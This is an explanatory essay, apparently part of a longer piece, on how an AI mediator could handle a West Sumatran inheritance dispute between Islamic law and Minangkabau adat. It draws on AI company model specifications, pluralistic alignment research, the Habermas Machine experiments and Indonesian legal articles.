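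Anthropic compares Claude's position on contested questions to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across deep divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This balance does not extend to facts for which the evidence is clear. Anthropic wants Claude to handle conflicts between value systems fairly, without treating the systems as more alike than they are.

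This approach comes closest to refusing to rank the systems while keeping a minimum of widely shared norms, such as opposition to exploitation and abuse. Anthropic has relied less on human rights documents over time. Kolt and colleagues note that Claude's original 2023 constitution contained principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the revised one does not. Anthropic also asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, so Claude should tell the daughter that a court would probably not award her 120. Telling her this would answer the main objection to treating the systems as equals.

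OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's rules, revised in October 2026, are organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. A chain of command determines whose instructions count. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it this way: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this arrangement partly by arguing that the company would otherwise have to judge moral questions very broadly.

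State law is one of the boundaries. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the previous one and finds that its highest level of rules now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". Mowshowitz thought this a change for the worse, though most of the older elements remain. The word "applicable" does not resolve the family's dispute, because the relatives disagree about which law applies. But leaving the field with the clan would not violate any law that binds the parties, so the boundary would rarely matter in their case.

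Human rights are another boundary. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* published a year earlier (2025) called human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission in a passage about severe harms. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines in that passage have not changed. They concern acts such as crimes against humanity, so they are unlikely to settle whether a daughter should receive 70 or 105 from a house.

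Objectivity remains a strong default. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they prefer. If this applies to law, the son can ask for an Islamic answer, but saying he is a Muslim is not enough reason for the model to give him only that. OpenAI also tells the model to learn about people's intentions from earlier conversations and to follow relevant social norms. A model that remembers years of the son's questions about prayer might reasonably conclude that he wants an Islamic answer, so the instructions could conflict.

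OpenAI's rules come closest to letting the parties choose, within limits set by the state and the company, so they share that answer's weakness. The chain of command settles a conflict between a developer and a user, but if the son and his cousins use one assistant together, they are all users and it doesn't settle their dispute. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI wants its models to follow "relevant" norms, but the relatives disagree about which norms are relevant.

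Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended, so these documents show what the companies aim for more than how the models behave. The documents also leave much to whoever builds a mediation service. Anthropic lets such an operator specify which users have authority over which matters. An operator could let clan elders explain adat and a religious judge explain the Islamic shares. It could also give the son the final say over how the AI describes the field, and his cousins might never find out.

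## How an AI mediator can handle such a dispute step by step

If the mediator followed a published procedure, the cousins could find out who controls the description of the field. The nine steps below are an original proposal that combines practices from mediators, courts and AI research. Nobody has tested them together.

1. Say who runs the mediation, what the mediator can do and what it cannot decide.
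2. Ask each person where they live and whose interpretation they would accept on each question.
3. Ask each person in private whether anyone is threatening them.
4. Describe each system in words its followers accept, including their disagreements with one another.
5. Mark what mandatory law fixes and what a court would enforce.
6. Look for results that more than one system supports.
7. Draft several options.
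8. Send questions about what a system permits to people with standing to answer them.
9. Record which system supports each term.

According to Cho and colleagues, a mediator usually introduces the process, hears the parties, lists the issues, collects possible solutions, refines them and closes the mediation. The proposal puts most of its extra work before the list of issues, because heading that list "the estate" would already treat the field as part of the estate.

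### Before anyone discusses shares

Suppose the widow, the son, the daughter, two of the cousins and the clan's senior uncle join a call with an AI mediator. It first tells them, "I can explain rules and draft terms. I can't decide what Islam or adat requires, and any of you can stop at any time." It then names the company that runs it and lists what it will refuse to do, such as help with terms that someone accepts under threat. The peace mediators Hellmüller and colleagues interviewed recommended this kind of openness. The uncle asks whether the company will keep what he says about the clan's land, and he needs an answer before he says any more.

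The mediator then asks, "Whose answer would you accept about the house, and whose about the field?" The son names a religious teacher for both. One of his cousins names the same teacher for the house but the uncle for the field. The question adapts Lederach's exercise about whom people would go to for help. It works better than asking which law they believe in, because many people accept one authority for some property and another for the rest. The mediator also asks where everyone lives, since Wang and Suresh advise chatbots to ask for a missing location or state the scope of the answer. All six live in West Sumatra, so Indonesian courts could hear the case.

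Next, the mediator talks to each party privately. It asks the daughter what would happen at home if she refused an offer. She says that her brother would sulk for a month but that she would keep her home and her work. It also asks her again whose interpretation she accepts, because in front of her brother she may have given the name he expected. Boyd recommended this kind of separate questioning to the government of Ontario. The son needs a private conversation too, because an uncle can put pressure on a nephew. The mediator should repeat these conversations before anyone signs, because threats may begin only once terms have been proposed.

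### Describing the systems and their limits

Back in the joint session, the mediator summarizes: "If the field was your father's, under the Compilation his widow gets 45, his son 210 and his daughter 105. If it was the clan's, the clan keeps the field, worth 120, and the widow, son and daughter get 30, 140 and 70 from the house." It asks both sides to correct the summary. The uncle objects to putting a price on land that nobody may sell, so the mediator removes the figure. A description of a system is good enough when someone who follows the system would use it to explain the system to a stranger. Opponents' descriptions often fail this test because they describe only the system's harshest result.

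The mediator should also report disagreement within each system. Minangkabau Muslims have argued for generations about clan land. The scholar Ahmad Khatib condemned passing property to nephews instead of children and compared it to consuming the wealth of orphans. Others liken ancestral land to a *waqf*, an Islamic endowment, reserved for a family's descendants. The mediator should tell the son that a respected scholar took his side, but also that other Muslims disagree, so that he doesn't think his faith requires him to fight for the field.

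The mediator then explains what the courts would do, including that a religious court would probably not award the widow and daughter 120 each. It also tells the daughter that she doesn't need to wait for her brother's agreement, because Article 188 of the *Lampiran kompilasi hukum islam* lets any heir ask the religious court to divide an estate if another heir refuses. Some protections apply whatever the family wants. For example, if the daughter were a child, Article 184 would require a guardian appointed through a judge, and her own consent would not be enough. This step follows the example of Baker, who told the Orthodox couple in London at the start which powers the court would keep.

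When the mediator looks for overlap, it finds that the two systems agree on more than the division of the house. Under Article 189, heirs should keep farmland of less than two hectares in one piece and use it for their common benefit. If some of them need money, others may buy them out. So if the field is that small, both systems favour keeping it whole, though they differ over who benefits. If the son wins, he might get a share in a field that he has to run with his mother and sister, rather than the 70 in cash he may have imagined, unless one of them can afford to buy him out.

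### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a language model can be pluralistic, meaning that it can serve people who disagree.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

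A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a school of philosophy or a culture. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Overton pluralism suits the step where the mediator describes the systems to the whole family, because everyone should hear every serious position. But including only views held by "a significant part of the population" is dangerous for a small people. Most Indonesians are not Minangkabau, so a national poll might put the clan's rule outside the Overton window. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, therefore asks researchers to state whether success is judged by a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. It also identifies an opportunity for models that show the range of reasonable views within one group,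 which a mediator needs to do when explaining how Muslims disagree about clan land.

Sorensen and colleagues warn that presenting a badly chosen range of answers can produce false balance, and they suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. The mediator does something similar when it reports what a court would probably award.

Steerable pluralism suits private work with one person. If the son asks what his religion requires, the model should reason from Islamic sources without mixing in adat. But a broad label can hide differences among the people it covers. A model steered by the label "Muslim" might answer as if the son rejects clan land, although many Minangkabau Muslims do not.

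Distributional pluralism suits none of the nine steps. If 70% of people in the province would leave the field with the clan, the model would give that answer to about seven families in ten and the opposite answer to the rest, even though their circumstances were the same. Developers could still use this approach before the mediator meets any family, to test the procedure on simulated relatives whose opinions vary as much as real people's do.

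### A settlement that people accept for different reasons

The mediator now drafts several options, because a single proposal would look like a ruling. The family could divide the house and let a court decide who owns the field. The clan could keep the field and give the widow part of the harvest. Or the clan could keep the field, and the family could divide the house by Islamic shares, with the son giving his sister 35 of his 140. In Waldman's terms, the mediator educates the family about norms and advocates only the limits it announced at the start.

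The family chooses the option with the gift. The son and daughter each end up with 105 of the house's 240, and the widow with the remaining 30.

The cousins can accept this because the clan loses nothing and the agreement treats the land as adat does. The son can accept it because Islamic shares govern everything his father indisputably owned, and he makes the gift himself. The daughter receives as much as her brother, which is what she wanted from the civil code. A strict believer in her position could accept the same 105 because it equals her Islamic share of both properties.

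In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes such results. People in legal disputes agree on an outcome and on modest reasons for it, but they "need not agree on fundamental principle." When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. The son and his cousins cannot agree on whether Islam or adat ranks higher, but they can agree on who will plant the field next season. Sunstein thinks such agreements promote stability and let people show respect, since nobody has to renounce a conviction to settle.

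The mediator has to word the agreement so that neither side accepts the other's view of who owned the field. It can write "The clan keeps the field". If it wrote that the heirs "give" the field to the clan, the uncle would be accepting that the field had been theirs. If it wrote that the field "was never part of the estate", the son would be conceding the argument.

The widow has the weakest reason to sign. She receives 30, which is 15 less than if the field counted as her husband's and 90 less than she asked for. The son's gift goes to her daughter, not to her. She may still prefer a certain 30 to a lawsuit over another 15. The mediator should tell her in private that the others gain more from this agreement and ask what she needs. A right to live in the house for the rest of her life might be worth more to her than the extra 15, though her children would then wait longer for their money.

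If a settlement leaves the principles unstated, then when the next man in the clan dies, his children and his sister's children can have the same argument again. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, applies Sunstein's idea to AI and suggests guiding models with concrete cases that people decide the same way despite choosing different principles. This could help a mediator find options that have worked for other families, but it could also turn one family's compromise into a rule for the whole province. The son agreed to leave this field with the clan and did not agree to set a precedent about clan land, so an operator should ask before using his settlement to train the next mediator.

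### Whether Islamic law permits the gift

Article 210 of the Compilation lets a person who is at least 21, of sound mind and free from coercion give away up to a third of his or her property in front of two witnesses. The property must belong to the giver. If the son owns nothing except his 140 from the house, a gift of 35 is a quarter of his property, which is within the limit.

The limit gives the family another reason to word the term about the field carefully. On the son's broadest claim, he owns 210, including 70 from the field. If the agreement described leaving the field with the clan as his gift, he would be giving away 70 + 35 = 105, which is half of what he owns and exceeds the one-third limit.

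Article 171 defines a gift as voluntary and without anything in return. If the son pays 35 so that his sister will drop her demand for civil shares, a jurist could call the payment a price rather than a gift. The family could rely instead on an agreed division under Article 183, which Aziz (2022), in *Pembagian Harta Warisan Secara Kekeluargaan*, reads as allowing one heir to give up a share to another.

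Some jurists object to this route as well. *Ishlah dalam Takhruj Menurut Hanafiyah Versus Ishlah dalam Kompilasi Hukum Islam*, an Indonesian comparison of the Compilation with Hanafi law, describes a disagreement over what is compulsory in Islamic inheritance. One side holds that both the shares and the manner of division are fixed, so a negotiated division departs from Islamic principles. The other holds that only the heirs and their shares are fixed, which leaves the division to the family. A gift made after the division avoids this objection because each heir has already received the prescribed share.

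Indonesia's Islamic rules appear to permit the payment by either route, but each route has an objection that a devout son might care about. An AI mediator can explain both routes and the objections to them, but it lacks the standing to choose. It asks the religious teacher whether the son may give his sister 35 after the division, as part of a family settlement. It asks the uncle whose signature is needed on the clan's behalf. These questions are easier to answer than "which law applies?", so this step comes after the drafting.

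The daughter takes a risk if the family divides the house in May and the son promises his gift for June, because he may change his mind. The family could do both on the same day, much as the couple in Baker's case completed their religious divorce and their court order within hours. The son should also understand that he cannot recover the 35 later, because under Article 212 only a parent can take back a gift, and only from a child.

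The mediator then records the support for each term.

| Term | Support in Islamic law | Support in adat |
|---|---|---|
| The clan keeps the field | An estate contains only what the dead person owned, and most local religious leaders leave clan land to custom | The clan owns the land and nobody may divide it |
| The house gives the widow 30, the son 140 and the daughter 70 | Articles 176 and 180 | The compromise of 1952 and 1968 |
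| The son gives the daughter 35 | Article 210, or Article 183 if the teacher prefers a settlement between heirs | None needed, because the son's share of the house is his own |

The record should name the person who confirmed each entry, so that a court or a relative can check it later. Boyd wanted religious arbitrators to supply a written statement of their principles for a similar reason. The record should stay separate from the signed agreement. If the family signed both, the son would be endorsing adat's account of the field and his cousins would be endorsing his account of the estate, and they would lose the benefit of agreeing for different reasons.

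### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment in AI mediation also aimed to find wording that people with different opinions would endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Groups of about five people discussed questions of British policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings the way a ranked-choice election combines votes. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves, criticised the winner in private and ranked a set of revised statements.

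The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups that compared the machine with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and a cash incentive but were not professionals. The machine's advantage was modest, though the language models it used are now several generations old.

Opinions within groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among another 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Opinions seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain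 the change more than the AI does.

The machine took account of minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements and a greater weight, 0.36, in the revised ones. A virtual assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, produced similar gains in agreement. The assembly's opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, but not on Brexit.

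Habermas thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were using his name for publicity, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about an interview-based newspaper report. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) states that he did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement and keeps people apart, leaving them to write and rate opinions while the machine does the rest.

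The researchers anticipated part of this criticism. They noted that a person may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement without sharing the view it expresses, and they acknowledged that private exchanges lose the gestures and relationships of a meeting. Their answer is reasonable for a consultation among strangers but weaker for a clan, whose members will go on living beside each other and may need to hear an apology from a cousin rather than approve a written statement.

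Later work has mostly tried to involve more people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses how designers could change the rule for combining rankings, for example to give minorities more weight. The rules tested in an earlier version of the system ranged from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take so much of participants' time.

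None of this is easy to apply to the rice field, because the uncle has a duty, not just an opinion about policy. A person can change their mind about the voting age without wronging anyone, but the uncle holds the field for the clan, including members not yet born, so finding a statement persuasive does not entitle him to sign it away. A ranking records his duty as a strong preference, which other people's preferences can outweigh.

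Compromise also works differently in this dispute than in the study. When the researchers placed opinions and group statements on a line from "disagree" to "agree", 96% of the statements fell within the range of the members' opinions. Here, the midpoint between the son and his cousins would be to sell half the field, which adat forbids as firmly as selling all of it.

A mediator could adapt the method by letting each person mark terms they believe they are forbidden to accept. It would discard any draft containing such a term and let the family rank the rest. The son might mark everything he dislikes as forbidden, so the mediator would need to check each claim with the teacher or the uncle. With that check, the Habermas Machine's method seems well suited to a narrow task, such as finding a sentence about the field that both sides will sign.

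A less ambitious tool may be enough for much of the conversation. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, though neither changed their position on policy. This would suit a mediator between two systems of law, who needs the cousins to listen to the son but does not need them to stop believing in adat.

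### Where the procedure fails

The procedure relies on finding terms acceptable under both systems, and some questions have none. Suppose an English court has ended an Orthodox Jewish couple's marriage but the husband refuses to give a get. The wife is single under English law but still married under Jewish law. The family in West Sumatra could divide their dispute between a house and a field, but a person's marital status can't be divided. Leaving the principle unstated doesn't help either, because the practical question is whether she may remarry, which English law allows and Jewish law forbids.

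The usual search for trades could make matters worse by letting the husband exchange the get for money. The mediator should exclude the get from any trade, state the wife's position under each system, and refer the couple to a beth din. It cannot simply press the husband to agree, since rabbis may treat a get given under improper pressure as invalid. If he still refuses, the mediator cannot help her further through this procedure.

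It also fails a frightened niece if nobody notices her fear, which can be hard to see in typed answers. A person she chooses could meet her alone, which is better than asking her another written question, but she may have no such person. If she discloses a threat, the mediator should stop the mediation and help her reach someone who can protect her. It should not tell the others why it stopped, because the explanation could reveal her disclosure to the person she fears. He may become suspicious even if the mediator gives no reason.

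An assistant cannot carry out half the steps when only one party asks it for advice. If it is talking only to the son, it cannot ask his cousins whose interpretation they accept or have them correct its description of adat. It can still help him prepare his case, but it should not call its suggestion a fair settlement, since it has heard only one side.

### The cost of questions and long answers

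The mediator asks each person seven questions, three about residence and authority and four about consent. With six people, that makes 42 answers before anyone discusses shares. At two minutes per answer, a human mediator working alone would need nearly an hour and a half. An AI can hold all six conversations at once and finish in about a quarter of an hour, though people may still resent answering seven questions from a machine before it tells them anything.

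Not every dispute is worth this much effort. A mediator should generally ask a question only if the answer could change its advice. It should ask where the field came from and when the couple acquired the house, because its advice depends on both. The exception is the screening questions, which the mediator should ask even though most people will answer that nobody is threatening them.

Long answers create a similar problem. Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton pluralism requires long responses, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that longer answers typically contain a few different perspectives. A worried daughter reading on her phone may stop after the first paragraph. If that paragraph gives the Islamic shares and adat isn't explained until the fourth, the mediator has in effect made Islamic law the default without telling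 her.

The mediator can state the disagreement and the source of the figures in its opening sentence. It might tell her, "You would get 105 under the Compilation if the field was your father's, or 70 if it was the clan's, as your cousins say." It can leave the history of the compromise, the jurists' arguments and the articles on gifts until she asks, but it should make sure she has seen the terms that affect her before she signs.
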